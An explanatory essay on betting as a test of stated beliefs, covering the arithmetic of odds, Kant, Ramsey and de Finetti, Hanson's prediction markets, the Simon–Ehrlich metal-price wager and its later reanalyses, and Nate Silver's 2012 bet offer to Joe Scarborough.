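# Betting on one's stated beliefs, from economists' wagers to disputes about AI

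## What a bet reveals, and how economists came to ask for one

Betting on one's stated beliefs means backing a claim with money, on terms that someone who doubts the claim has agreed to. Some economists consider this close to an obligation, as do many members of the rationalist community around LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. They think a person who states a confident factual belief should accept a fair bet on it or soften the claim. This expectation is the betting norm. The best-known wager in its history is the one the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made over metal prices in 1980. More recent wagers concern when AI will match human abilities, what it will do to economic growth, and whether humanity will survive it.

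### The parts of a bet

Robin Hanson's *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1990) describes a minimal bet. John bets Mary $5, at even odds, that it will rain next Monday. They do not entirely trust each other, so they put the terms in writing and each give $5 to Frank, whom they both trust. On Tuesday the winner collects the $10.

The claim is that it will rain, and the deadline is the end of Monday. The stakes are the $5 that each side stands to lose, and the odds are the ratio between the stakes, here 1:1. Frank, a third party, holds the money in escrow until the bet is decided. John and Mary have not agreed whether a drizzle at John's house counts as rain or whether the gauge at the airport must register something. The written rules that settle such questions are the resolution criteria, and an adjudicator decides where they leave room for judgement. Hanson then replaces Frank with a bank that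 pays a local meteorologist to judge. The criteria are fairly easy to settle for rain, but for a claim about the state of the world in ten years, they can be harder to agree on than the money.

### The break-even probability

Suppose one bettor puts up a stake *a* and the other puts up *b*. If the first bettor thinks her chance of winning is *p*, then she expects to gain *b* with probability *p* and to lose *a* with probability 1 − *p*. On average that comes to

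*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a*, which equals *p* × (*a* + *b*) − *a*.

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than her break-even probability, *a* / (*a* + *b*), which is her own stake divided by the sum of both stakes.

Suppose Anna risks $60 to win $240 if an event happens. The stakes total $300, so she breaks even if the event has a 20% chance of happening (60/300). If the chance is 30%, she gains $30 on average (0.3 × 240 − 0.7 × 60), and if it is 10%, she loses $30 on average. Ben takes the other side, risking $240 to win $60, so he breaks even with an 80% chance of winning and profits on average only if the event has less than a 20% chance of happening. The two break-even figures always add up to 100% because both bettors are dividing the same pot.

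So a bet at these odds makes sense to both of them only if Anna puts the event above 20% and Ben puts it below. Say she thinks 30% and he thinks 5%. She expects to gain $30 and he expects to gain $45. The total, $75, is the gap between their probabilities (25 points) times the $300 pot. The bet only moves money between them, and they can expect this combined gain only because at least one of them is wrong. If both thought 30%, no odds would let both expect a profit. If Anna thought 60% and Ben 30%, both would want the same side at a break-even of 20%, but they could still bet at any break-even between 30% and 60%. So two people who can't agree on one set of odds may still disagree about the event.

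An accepted bet shows a limit on each person's belief. Anna's $60 is evidence that she thinks the event is at least 20% likely, but she might think it 21% or 99% likely. To learn more, Ben has to offer her worse odds until she refuses. Someone who calls an event nearly certain but won't risk $60 to win $60 is either less sure than he claimed or has another reason to refuse. The arithmetic holds only if the bettor values every dollar equally, the loser will pay, and a dollar in ten years is worth as much as a dollar today. These conditions are roughly met when the stakes are small and the deadline is near, but not when the stakes are large, the deadline is distant, or the claim is about catastrophe.

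### Betting as a measure of belief

The idea that a wager tests a belief is much older than these arguments. Immanuel Kant set it out near the end of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He separates persuasion, a judgement whose grounds lie only in the person who makes it, from conviction, whose grounds hold for anyone who reasons. The two can look alike to the person making the judgement. Kant calls betting the usual touchstone for telling mere persuasion from firm belief. A man who speaks as if he could not be wrong will happily bet one ducat (about 3.5 grams of gold), but at ten ducats he notices for the first time that he may be mistaken. Asked to imagine staking the happiness of his whole life, he becomes very hesitant. Kant concludes that this practical kind of belief comes in degrees. His example is a doctor who must treat a patient in danger, judges consumption the likeliest illness,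 and treats for that while knowing that another doctor might judge better.

Kant changes the size of the stake and never mentions odds. That blurs his test, because a man who refuses to bet ten ducats may just be short of money. Merle (2025) points out a further limit in *Kant's wager*: if conviction implies willingness to bet, then refusal counts against conviction, but acceptance does not establish it. Kant also ran into the problem of resolution criteria. He wrote that he would stake everything he had on at least one of the visible planets being inhabited, if some experience could settle the question. None could in his day, so he risked nothing by making the offer.

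In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently turned betting from a test of belief into a way to measure it. Gillies gives the dates in *The subjective theory*. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926 and read much of it to the Moral Sciences Club at Cambridge. It was published in 1931, a year after he died at 26. De Finetti said he had a complete exposition ready by April 1928, and he published first, in 1930. Gillies prefers his fuller account, *La prévision* (1937).

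They had to explain what a probability is when it applies to a single event, such as tomorrow's rain. John Maynard Keynes had answered that probabilities are logical relations between propositions, which the mind can perceive. Ramsey replied that he did not perceive them and suspected that nobody else did either. If a probability is instead a person's degree of belief, it needs a measure. Strength of feeling can't be that measure, because people have hardly any feeling about their firmest beliefs. (Gillies's example is cutting a slice of bread in the full belief that it will not poison him.) Ramsey chose to measure a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it, and the old way of finding that out was to "propose a bet, and see what are the lowest odds which he will accept". He answered the complaint that betting is a peculiar activity by saying that people bet all the time, since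 anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run.

Gillies describes the measurement as a small experiment. Mr B names a number *q* for some event, and only then does Ms A choose a stake *S*. Mr B pays her *q* × *S* and receives *S* if the event happens. With *q* at 20% and *S* at $300, he pays $60 for a chance at $300, as in Anna's bet, so *q* is his break-even probability. But Ms A may also make *S* negative, which reverses the roles. Mr B does not know which side he will end up on, so he gains nothing by naming a number above or below what he thinks. Gillies compares him to a share dealer who must name a price without knowing whether the customer wants to buy or sell. John and Mary each knew their side from the start, so their wager gave only a limit on each person's probability, whereas this experiment gives a figure.

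A person's numbers must also be consistent with each other. If Mr B names 60% for rain and 60% for no rain, Ms A can set both stakes at $10, collect $12, and pay back $10 whether or not it rains. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that a set of betting quotients avoids such guaranteed losses if and only if it obeys the axioms of probability. The rules of probability thus follow from consistency in betting, with no need for Keynes's relations.

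Ramsey and de Finetti disagreed about what to stake. Ramsey worried that large sums frighten people and small ones bore them, and tried to define stakes in units of satisfaction. De Finetti, at least early on, used money. He had his students name betting quotients for Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter, who knew more about football than anyone else, nearly always did best. Yet de Finetti thought a quotient described the bettor; as Berkovitz explains, he rejected altogether the idea that it estimated some true chance in the world. Gillies accepts betting as a reasonable measure of belief in many cases, but not of belief in a universal scientific law, where the believer could never collect on the bet.

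### Hanson's markets

Unlike Ramsey and de Finetti, Hanson wanted scholars to bet. In a paper he presented at a conference on gambling in London in July 1990, while a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute, he wrote that academics are rewarded "mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right". Peer review bases publication, grants and tenure on what other insiders think today, and a researcher who is proved right twenty years after failing to get tenure gains little from it.

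Hanson had a precedent from around 1651, when chemical physicians whom the medical schools had shut out challenged their rivals to a trial. They proposed taking 200 or 500 poor patients with fevers and pleurisies out of the hospitals, dividing them by lot between the two sides, and counting the funerals. Each side was to put down 300 florins. Hanson's own main example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted it. If Wegener could have offered a token bet at 1:4, with geologists to judge in a century, he would have been claiming at least a 20% chance of vindication. Ridicule alone would not have changed that figure. His opponents would have had to put up money to push it down or let it stand, along with what it implied about the worth of his research.

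A bet between two people can be turned into a market by replacing it with coupons that anyone can trade. In Hanson's example, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if it rains and the other worth $10 if it does not. The bank takes no risk because exactly one of the two will pay. Mary buys the pair, keeps the coupon she believes in and sells the other to John, or to anybody else, for $5. Once many people trade these coupons, they have a market price, and a price of $3.20 for the rain coupon amounts to a consensus that the chance of rain is 32%. Hanson called this mechanism "idea futures", and people later came to call it a prediction market.

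John and Mary's bet needs two people who can find each other and who disagree around the same odds, and it yields one limit on each of their beliefs. A market always has a price to trade at, and that price concerns the claim itself, whoever is trading. Traders can also leave early. Wegener or his children could have sold as the evidence came in, without waiting for the judges. But a market needs traders, though Hanson remarks that "two people making a bet is a very thin market ..." It also needs enough money to pay a judge. In Hanson's example, a $10 market that may spend a tenth of its funds on judging has $1 for a meteorologist who charges $5. His remedy is a lottery in which the market gambles its $10 for a chance at $50. If it wins, it can afford the judge, and if it loses, all the coupons become worthless and no verdict is needed.

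The 1990 paper already includes the betting norm, as an aside about manners. Hanson wanted academics to back their claims with at least token bets. He thought that where a market price exists, people may fairly ask those who disagree with it whether they have made "investments commensurate with their wealth and the fuss they are making".

Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) argues that a market on a scientific question adds little to what scientists already know, because only an experiment yields real information about a hypothesis and few traders will have run one. The rest contribute opinions. Hanson had offered an answer of sorts twenty-five years earlier, in an invented story about the mass of the neutrino. A foundation puts millions into subsidising a market, and a laboratory spends $300,000 on a measurement, bets on its secret result, then publishes and comes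 away with $400,000. This works as long as somebody supplies the subsidy. The market that prompted the 2015 discussion did not need such a laboratory, because it ran alongside a project that was already repeating psychology experiments, and traders bet on which results would fail to replicate. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), the economists behind the market, at the Stockholm School of Economics, got the idea from Hanson's paper, which came up in conversation in a bar.

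Hanson's second large proposal applied the same device to government. He dated his short manifesto August 2000 and published the full paper, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, in a journal in 2013. In *Futarchy*, he complains that nations, including rich democracies, keep adopting harmful policies that well-informed people disapproved of beforehand. Putting the experts in charge would not help, he argues, since they might govern for their own benefit and would soon stop being the relevant experts. Under futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps an improved version of GDP, and betting markets would choose the policies.

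The method uses bets that are cancelled if their condition isn't met. Suppose traders pay $52 for a contract that will pay out the welfare index if a tariff bill passes, and $49 for one that will pay out the same index if the bill fails. After the vote, trades in the contract whose condition wasn't met are cancelled and the traders get their money back. The $3 gap between the prices is the market's estimate of how much the bill would raise the index, and under Hanson's basic rule the bill becomes law if the first price is clearly higher. A bet between two people would show only that they disagree about the bill, without giving an estimate of its effect.

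### From George Mason University to LessWrong

Hanson's ideas reached futurists before they reached most economists. In *Idea futures*, Hanson (1992) restated the science proposal for *Extropy*, a magazine whose subjects included artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). The journal *Social Epistemology* published an academic version of the 1990 paper in 1995. By November 2005 Hanson was at George Mason University in Virginia, where the statistician Andrew Gelman met him over lunch. In *Questions about Futarchy*, Gelman (2005) reports that Hanson considered democracy overrated and gave Microsoft as a counterexample, since it is in effect a dictatorship and does pretty well.

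Several of Hanson's colleagues there also wrote popular blogs, where the academic proposal became a habit of argument. Alex Tabarrok supplied the slogan that a bet is a tax on bullshit. Bryan Caplan, who has kept a long public record of his own bets, wrote in Econlib's *Advantage Kant* (2011) that the ducat passage, which his colleague Tyler Cowen had passed on, had raised his low opinion of Kant. In Econlib's *Kant on Betting* (2014), he came across the same passage by another route and raised his opinion again.

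Cowen opposed the whole idea. He argued that science, journalism and corporate innovation had long succeeded mostly without small personal bets, and sometimes while banning them, and he called the quest for comeuppance "a misallocation of personal resources". Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Suspecting Truth-Hiders* that existing institutions deserve some deference, but that one which discourages truth-telling, especially about itself, invites suspicion, just as an inspector who finds a restaurant hiding things assumes private gain. This is a fair reason to suspect people who avoid every test of their claims, but a weaker reason to think the test has to be a bet. Cowen had said that scientists and journalists already have other personal stakes in their ideas.

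When Hanson likened bets to arguments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he made this reply, readers raised a different objection. One imagined two engineers, one who offers a bet that his circuit works and another who supplies an analysis of hers. If the first is famous for never being wrong, his opinion is informative without the bet, and if he is not, the bet shows only that he is sure of himself. Another reader brought up suicide bombers, whose sincerity nobody doubts. A defender answered that most people would take some notice if they learned where a famous investor had secretly put his money. The objectors seem to be right that a bet is evidence first about the bettor, and about the world only as far as the bettor tends to know the subject, which was the advantage of de Finetti's porter. A further comment was that private bets tend to default to odds of 1:1, which suit people with conventional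 opinions. Someone with a valuable idea that has a 20% chance of being true would be foolish to accept them, which is why Wegener needed his 1:4.

Overcoming Bias began as a group blog, and one of its main contributors was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. He founded LessWrong as an offshoot in February 2009, and his essays gave its users a shared set of ideas. The essays lean heavily on Bayesian reasoning, in which a person holds beliefs as probabilities, as Ramsey and de Finetti did, and revises them as evidence arrives. Hanson's markets were hard to build, and in 1990 he had noted that betting markets on science appeared to be legal only in Great Britain, but a private wager needed no exchange. LessWrong users routinely write things like "I'd say 90%", and a reader who thinks 60% can propose a bet with a break-even of 75%, in which the first person risks three dollars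 to win one, and see whether that person accepts.

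## The Simon–Ehrlich wager on metal prices, 1980 to 1990

The most famous wager of this kind grew out of a quarrel about population. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. It sold over two million copies, and according to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), a friend's tribute written just after his death at 93, Ehrlich appeared on the *Tonight Show* more than twenty times. He argued that a growing population would eventually need more than the planet could produce. He forecast famines and expected minerals and other resources to become much more expensive as they ran short.

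Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, believed that a larger population also has more people to solve problems. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, he theorized that a shortage raises the price, and people respond by using less, searching for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling, until the price falls below its level before the shortage. Legal Planet gives the example of Bakelite, an early plastic that replaced ivory in billiard balls after ivory became expensive.

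Simon and Ehrlich both accepted that scarcity raises prices, so they could bet on prices. Ehrlich had written that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Simon replied in *Social Science Quarterly*. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) recounts that he offered to bet $10,000 that raw materials outside government control would not become more expensive in the long run. His opponent could choose the materials and any date more than a year away.

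Ehrlich accepted with two physicists, John Harte and John Holdren. In *Betrayal of Science and Reason* (1996), he and his wife Anne wrote that the three had known all along that metals were not a critical indicator. They worried more about soils, forests, groundwater and the loss of species. They took the bet anyway because they did not want to hear Simon say that environmental scientists would not back their words with money, and because they thought they had a good chance of winning.

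### The terms

Ehrlich's group chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later the two sides would price the same quantities again, adjusting for inflation with the US Consumer Price Index. Simon would pay the difference if the basket was worth more than $1,000 in 1980 money, and Ehrlich's group would pay if it was worth less. Simon had cut the amount from $10,000 to $1,000, saying that he cared about the principle, and Ehrlich's group complained. According to HumanProgress, the contract, dated 6 October 1980, also had a clause that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990.

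For each metal, the payment was $200 times the percentage change in its real price. A 24% rise in copper would have earned Ehrlich's group $48, and a 24% fall would have cost them $48. The two sides added up the five results at the end.

Anna and Ben each knew exactly how much they could lose, but Simon did not. A price cannot fall below zero, so Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000, and only if all five metals became free. Prices have no upper limit. If the basket had tripled in real value, Simon would have owed $2,000, and if it had risen tenfold, he would have owed $9,000. In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski describe the bet as Simon's short sale of Ehrlich's portfolio, since a short seller profits when a price falls and has no limit on losses when it rises.

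The payment depended on how far prices moved as well as on which way, so the break-even probability does not apply to this kind of bet. Suppose someone in 1980 thought that the basket had a 60% chance of falling to $700 and a 40% chance of rising to $1,600. Its expected value would be $1,060 (0.6 × 700 + 0.4 × 1,600), so Ehrlich's side would be the better one for him, even though he thought it would probably lose. By signing, Ehrlich showed that his average forecast for the basket was above $1,000, and Simon showed that his was below, without either having to say how likely he thought he was to win.

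### The result

Over the next decade the world's population grew by more than 800 million, and all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Our World in Data, using average annual prices, finds that tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by a little over 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. If the bet had ended in 1989, nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than at the start.

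In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, so the basket had lost 57.6% of its real value. HumanProgress puts the real fall at 36%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the contract used September prices and the later analysts used annual ones. Ed Regis's 1997 profile of Simon in *Wired* gives tin as $8.72 a pound in 1980 and $3.88 in 1990, and chromium as $3.90 and $3.70. Consumer prices rose by nearly 60% over the decade, so on these figures tin lost about 72% of its real price and chromium about 40%. Without the inflation adjustment, Ehrlich's group would still have lost, but only about $330.

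David Kestenbaum (2014) reported for NPR that the cheque came to Simon's house in a small envelope, without a note. If Simon had kept the stake at $10,000, the cheque would have been for $5,760.70.

According to The Skeptical Liberal's *The Simon-Ehrlich Wager* (2005), Simon quickly reminded his supporters after winning that he had said only that he was more likely to win than to lose over any ten years, and that his chances improved with the length of the bet. He then offered to bet again for up to $20,000.

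The Ehrlichs blamed the business cycle. Oil prices had doubled in 1979, and a recession in the early 1980s slowed demand for industrial metals. Oil was also unusually expensive in 1980 and unusually cheap in 1990. The Ehrlichs pointed out that copper had cost $1,970 a ton in 1975 and $2,166 in 1989, in constant 1980 dollars. This is a weak defence, since anyone who chooses the dates afterwards can find a pair that supports their case, but it does show how much the outcome depended on the starting year. Much later, Ehrlich conceded to the friend who wrote for Legal Planet that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to appreciate how strongly markets push commodity prices down.

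### Rerunning the bet

Simon's claim about any ten-year period can be checked against US Geological Survey prices for all five metals, which go back to 1900. Dave McClintick, then an undergraduate, checked each decade of the twentieth century. He and Emmett reported in 2005 that Simon would have won five of the ten decades by large margins, as well as a single bet on the whole century.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, used every possible starting year instead of ten. For each year, they calculated what a basket with the same inflation-adjusted dollar amount of each metal would be worth ten years later. They repeated this with 25-year periods.

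In HumanProgress's analysis, Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy extended the price series to 2019 and divided each price by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers, which gives the working time needed to buy the metal. In a further version, they applied the war clause and left out years in which the United States was fighting, counting Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror. Emmett and Grabowski simulated possible price paths on which Simon and Ehrlich repeated the bet many times. Our World in Data treated each metal as a separate bet and compared its price at the start and end of each calendar decade.

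| Rerun | Bets compared | Share won by Simon's side |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 twenty-five-year periods | 40.5% |
| HumanProgress, prices in working time | 110 ten-year periods, 1900–2019 | 54.2% |
| HumanProgress, war years left out | 73 ten-year periods | 69.9% |
| *Better lucky than good* | simulated repeats | 37% |
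| Our World in Data | each metal in each decade | about half |

On the terms the two men signed, Simon's side would have lost more often than it won. His reminder to his supporters was wrong for ten-year periods, and a longer bet would barely have helped him. Kiel and colleagues conclude that in a gamble it is better to be lucky than good, and note that 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst ten-year periods for Ehrlich's side.

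Their 99 periods overlap, however, which makes them weaker evidence than 99 separate periods would be. A period ending in 1990 and one ending in 1991 share nine of their ten years, so the data contain only about ten separate decades. A single boom can also move the averages. In a working paper with data to 2007, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) put the average gain for Ehrlich's side at 10.5%. With the period from 1998 to 2008 added, the average was 12.8%. That period was the best for Ehrlich's side in the series.

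HumanProgress gets a different winner mainly because wages rose faster than prices. A metal whose price keeps up with inflation then takes less working time to buy, although it is no more plentiful compared with other goods. Measuring prices in working time is a sensible way to check whether workers can afford more copper, but Simon and Ehrlich had not agreed to it. The war filter is harder to defend. The contract's clause concerned one day in 1990, and by subtraction, Ehrlich would have won about three in four of the periods that the filter removes. Many of them probably end in the years after 2001, when commodity prices rose sharply.

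In quotations given by Sex, Drugs and Economics' *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), Emmett and Grabowski say that Simon should have bet against as many resources as possible. A wide basket tends to follow the overall price trend, which he believed was downward, while five metals can rise by chance. Letting Ehrlich choose the metals therefore added to Simon's risk. Ehrlich could have saved a few hundred dollars with a more varied basket, but he would still have lost.

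Simon's win was good evidence against Ehrlich's confidence about metals but poor evidence for Simon's general view. A reader in 1980 might have thought the two theories equally plausible, and expected Simon's side to win 60% of such bets if Simon was right about scarcity and 40% if Ehrlich was. The win should then have raised that reader's confidence in Simon's theory only from 50% to 60%. But Ehrlich had expected steep price rises. If his theory in its confident form gave Simon's side only a 10% chance, the same result should have raised the reader's confidence in Simon's theory to about 86%.

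### Metals as a stand-in for scarcity

John Tierney's 1990 *New York Times Magazine* article on the bet (its opening appears in Afflictor's *He Argues That Population Growth Constitutes Not A Crisis*) presented the five metals as standing for a view of the planet's ultimate limits. They were a poor test even of whether minerals are running out. Both men had made claims about the long run, as Our World in Data points out, but over ten years prices respond to recessions, politics and speculation. Over more than a century, the real prices of the five metals have moved up and down around roughly the same level, with chromium perhaps an exception. Yet the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. This is better evidence for Simon than the bet, and it does not depend on the starting year.

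*On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* (Lawn, 2010) raises a more basic objection, that prices measure a resource's scarcity relative to other resources, not how much of it is left. If every resource became scarcer at the same rate, relative prices might not move. Lawn considers both men unskilled and Simon lucky. The objection is reasonable for a bet on a few prices adjusted by a general price index, but it is harder to reconcile with output having grown so much at steady prices, unless market participants are failing to anticipate a shortage.

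Much of what worried Ehrlich has no market price. Legal Planet argues that clean air, a stable climate and the variety of species are public goods, which nobody owns or sells, so damage to them could grow without raising any price that Simon would have accepted for the bet. On this view Simon was right about traded commodities, which is well supported, and Ehrlich was right about the larger matter. But Ehrlich had also made broad predictions about people, and those did not come true. Paul Sabin (2013), in *Betting the Future of the Planet*, the closing chapter of his history *The Bet*, notes that world population kept growing without causing broad famine, and that life expectancy and incomes rose nearly everywhere. In 1994 Ehrlich and his co-authors put the best population for the planet at 1.5 to 2 billion and said that 5.5 billion clearly exceeded what it could sustain. By the time Sabin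 wrote, the population had grown by another 1.5 billion.

Sabin thinks observers concluded far too much from the bet. One fall in prices did not prove that markets will keep pushing mineral prices down, or that environmental worries were foolish. Simon might have lost if the bet had not begun in 1980, after a decade of mostly rising metal prices. Sabin also blames the quarrel for some of the harm to later debates. Conservative commentators have cited the wager as a reason to distrust warnings about climate change, although metal prices are not evidence about the climate. Simon liked to point out that American air and water were getting cleaner, without acknowledging that warnings from people like Ehrlich had helped bring about the laws that cleaned them.

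Some bets match the claim more closely than Simon and Ehrlich's did. In 2005 the investment banker Matthew Simmons bet Tierney and Rita Simon, Julian's widow, $5,000 that oil, then about $65 a barrel, would average more than $200 in 2010. It averaged $80, and Simmons lost. He had bet on the same thing he had forecast, the price of oil, so there was no argument about whether the bet tested his claim.

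### The bets that Simon refused

Simon wanted a rematch, and in 1995 he wrote in the *San Francisco Chronicle* that every measure of people's material welfare and their environment had improved, in the United States and worldwide. Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, responded by offering to bet $1,000 that each of fifteen trends would worsen over ten years, for a total of $15,000.

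Several trends concerned the atmosphere. The years 2002 to 2004 would be warmer than 1992 to 1994, and there would be more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in the air, more ozone near the ground and more sulphur dioxide over Asia. Per person, there would be less fertile cropland, less rice and wheat, and a smaller ocean catch. The list also included fewer surviving species, more deaths from AIDS, falling sperm counts and a wider gap in wealth between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

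Simon turned all of them down. He compared his forecast to predicting better athletic performances at the Olympics, and said his opponents wanted to bet on the condition of the track or the weather (quoted in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*). He wanted to bet on direct measures of welfare, and mentioned life expectancy, illness, food output, food prices and fish consumption, including farmed fish. *Care to Wager Again* (Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, 2021), the fullest study of the offer, attributes two other reasons to him. He thought that government meddling, or a failure to secure property rights, caused many environmental problems, so a bet on them would not test free markets. He also held a version of the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises while a poor country industrialises and falls once it is rich. On that view, more sulphur dioxide over Asia in 2004 would not be surprising.

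Ehrlich and Schneider would not switch to Simon's measures. They answered that he had claimed all trends were improving, so he should be willing to bet on any of them, and that they had picked bad ones because those needed fixing. They had chosen fifteen trends so that no single fluke could decide the outcome, and they meant to give their winnings to environmental charities.

Judging the trends as written, Desrochers and colleagues found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven by 2004 and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. Simon would have lost a net $10,000. With more recent data, Ehrlich and Schneider win nine and Simon three, and three are still unclear. AIDS deaths, for example, rose as Ehrlich and Schneider predicted but then fell steeply. Simon would have done well on his own measures, losing only on skin cancer. Between 1994 and 2004, the world's average life expectancy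 rose by 2.6 years to 68.7, and fish consumption per person rose by 7%.

Each side had proposed measures on which it could expect to win even if the other was largely right. Simon's refusal was reasonable for most of the fifteen trends, but he had invited them with his claim about every measure. Under the betting norm he should have either accepted the bet or softened the claim, and he did soften it by narrowing it to direct measures. However, he never formally offered to bet on his own list, so nobody learned whether Ehrlich would have accepted.

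Bryan Caplan, who admires Simon, draws a more hopeful lesson. He wrote in Econlib (2008) that Ehrlich felt free to predict mass starvation when nobody was betting, but had to settle for things like rising inequality once bets were on offer. In Bet On It he calls betting a truth serum, and says it works because both sides agree on the measure beforehand. The list of trends is much milder than *The Population Bomb*. But people who choose their own bets choose the ones they feel surest of, and they need not change what they say elsewhere. In a 2011 interview quoted by Sabin, Ehrlich still predicted that "society as we know it is going to collapse". Agreeing on a measure does not make it a good one either, since Ehrlich's group agreed to the metals though it thought them unimportant.

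### What later bettors copied

The wager was soon discussed in circles where people later argued about AI. In *ECON* (1997), a thread on the mailing list of the Extropians, the futurists whose magazine had printed Hanson's proposal for idea futures, Patrick Wilken asked for the true story. He had heard in a documentary that Simon had let Ehrlich's group choose only metals. (Simon's offer had included grain and oil.) Hanson had cited the wager in the 1995 version of his paper on gambling and science. He complained that editorial writers kept challenging Simon to bet on something more meaningful but would not put up any money themselves, and that their newspapers would not print Simon's letters of acceptance. He also wrote that almost anyone who took Simon's side over the previous two centuries would have won. By Kiel and colleagues' figures, that is false for the twentieth century. Caplan,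 who has since bet about AI, presents the wager as a model for settling disputes.

Later bettors kept much of Simon and Ehrlich's method. Simon made his challenge in public and named a sum, so readers could see who accepted and who did not. *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* (Econlib, 2025) describes how its author offered the economist Paul Krugman a version of the bet in 1997 and got no reply. That is weak evidence about Krugman's beliefs, since people ignore offers for many reasons.

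The bet was settled by published metal prices, which neither side controlled, so an adjudicator had almost nothing to decide. This is why a narrow proxy is tempting to anyone who wants to bet on a broad claim. The ten-year deadline gave a slow trend some time to appear, but it also meant a long wait for the result.

A public bet does not guarantee that the loser will change his mind. Meadows describes another bet from 1990, in which the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from a sceptic named Ellsaesser after 1990 ranked as the warmest year on all three measures used. Ellsaesser paid, said Hansen had been lucky, and kept his opinion.

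Simon and Ehrlich also relied on each other to pay, as no third party held their stakes. Ehrlich sent his cheque within two weeks of the deadline, although by then he thought the bet meant little. Simon, too, paid when he lost a later bet. In 1996 he bet David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University, $1,000 that the real price of timber would fall over the next five years. The price rose, and Simon conceded early and paid in 1997, the year before he died.

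## Nate Silver's 2012 offer and the slogan that a bet is a tax on unsupported claims

Nate Silver's 2012 offer, made in a few lines on Twitter, led to the betting norm's best-known slogan. The recipient never accepted the offer, whereas Simon and Ehrlich signed a contract and waited ten years for the result.

Nate Silver ran FiveThirtyEight, a *New York Times* blog that used opinion polls to estimate each candidate's probability of winning. In late October 2012 he gave President Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of beating Mitt Romney. Joe Scarborough, a former Republican congressman who hosted *Morning Joe* on MSNBC, replied that Obama's own campaign thought its chances were 50.1%. In a clip broadcast on a WNYC Studios programme, he said that anyone who thought the race was not a toss-up was an ideologue and a joke. Silver told the same programme that he simply counted how often candidates with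 a lead of two or three points in a swing state had won since 1968. Rieder (2012) noted in *Score This One for Nate Silver* that the two men were partly talking about different things, since a candidate can be the clear favourite in the electoral college while the national vote is close.

On 1 November Silver tweeted an offer to bet Scarborough on the election. If Obama won, Scarborough would give $1,000 to the American Red Cross, and if Romney won, Silver would. According to HuffPost (2012), Scarborough proposed that they both donate unconditionally, and Silver responded by doubling the stake to $2,000. Later that day Scarborough agreed to give $1,000 after a reader offered to match it.

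Silver told WNYC that Scarborough was "ducking the question". But an even-money bet is a poor test of someone who calls a race a toss-up, because he expects to break even. Silver had raised the stake, as Kant did with his ducats, but he needed to change the odds. By then he gave Obama a 79% chance of winning. If he had risked $2,000 of his own money against $1,000 of Scarborough's, he would still have expected to gain $370 (0.79 × 1,000 − 0.21 × 2,000). Someone who sincerely believed the race was a toss-up would have expected to gain $500 from taking the other side, so refusing would have been hard to explain. A reader of Econlib (2013) pointed out that even someone who firmly expected Romney to win could sensibly decline an even-money bet, because Intrade, an online prediction market, offered better terms.

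Obama won, and Silver's forecast was right in every state. Two weeks later Scarborough said on air that he had donated to hurricane relief in Silver's name, and he published a column that he called a "(semi) Apology". HuffPost (2012) later called this a lost bet, although Scarborough had never agreed to one. Obama's win was only modest evidence for Silver's forecast. Someone who thought Silver's 80.9% forecast of 2 November and Scarborough's toss-up equally credible should have become about 62% confident in Silver's after the win (0.809 / 1.309). The fifty correct states are stronger evidence, but weaker than fifty independent successes would be, because most states were never in doubt and polling errors in the others tend to go in the same direction.

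### The public editor and the blind bet

Margaret Sullivan, the paper's public editor, handled readers' complaints about its journalism. Mediaite's *NY Times’ Public Editor Deems Nate Silver’s Wager On Obama Win ‘Inappropriate’* reports that she thought Silver was right about the probabilities but that his offer was a bad idea. In her view, it would help critics who wanted to portray him as a partisan trying to sway the election, and it was inappropriate for someone the public saw as a *Times* journalist. CJR's *Audit Notes* (2012) says she was probably right on that narrow point. Rieder disagreed, asking why it was more partisan to back a prediction with cash than to make the prediction.

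Alex Tabarrok, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, replied on 2 November in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He took Sullivan's real concern to be that a bet gives the forecaster an interest in who wins. An ordinary bet on Obama would give Silver a reason to want an Obama victory and perhaps to shade his forecasts to encourage one.

Tabarrok answered that Silver did not have to bet on Obama. His model implied odds of between 3:1 and 4:1, and if he believed it, he should have been willing to take either side of a modest bet at those odds, with a coin toss deciding which. Tabarrok also proposed that the *Times* require its pundits to bet. The paper would put part of Silver's salary in escrow, choose a side at random, bet the money at his model's odds, and tell him which side he had been on only after the election. Because Silver would not know which result would pay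 him, Tabarrok concluded, he would be disinterested in the outcome but "very interested in the accuracy of the forecast".

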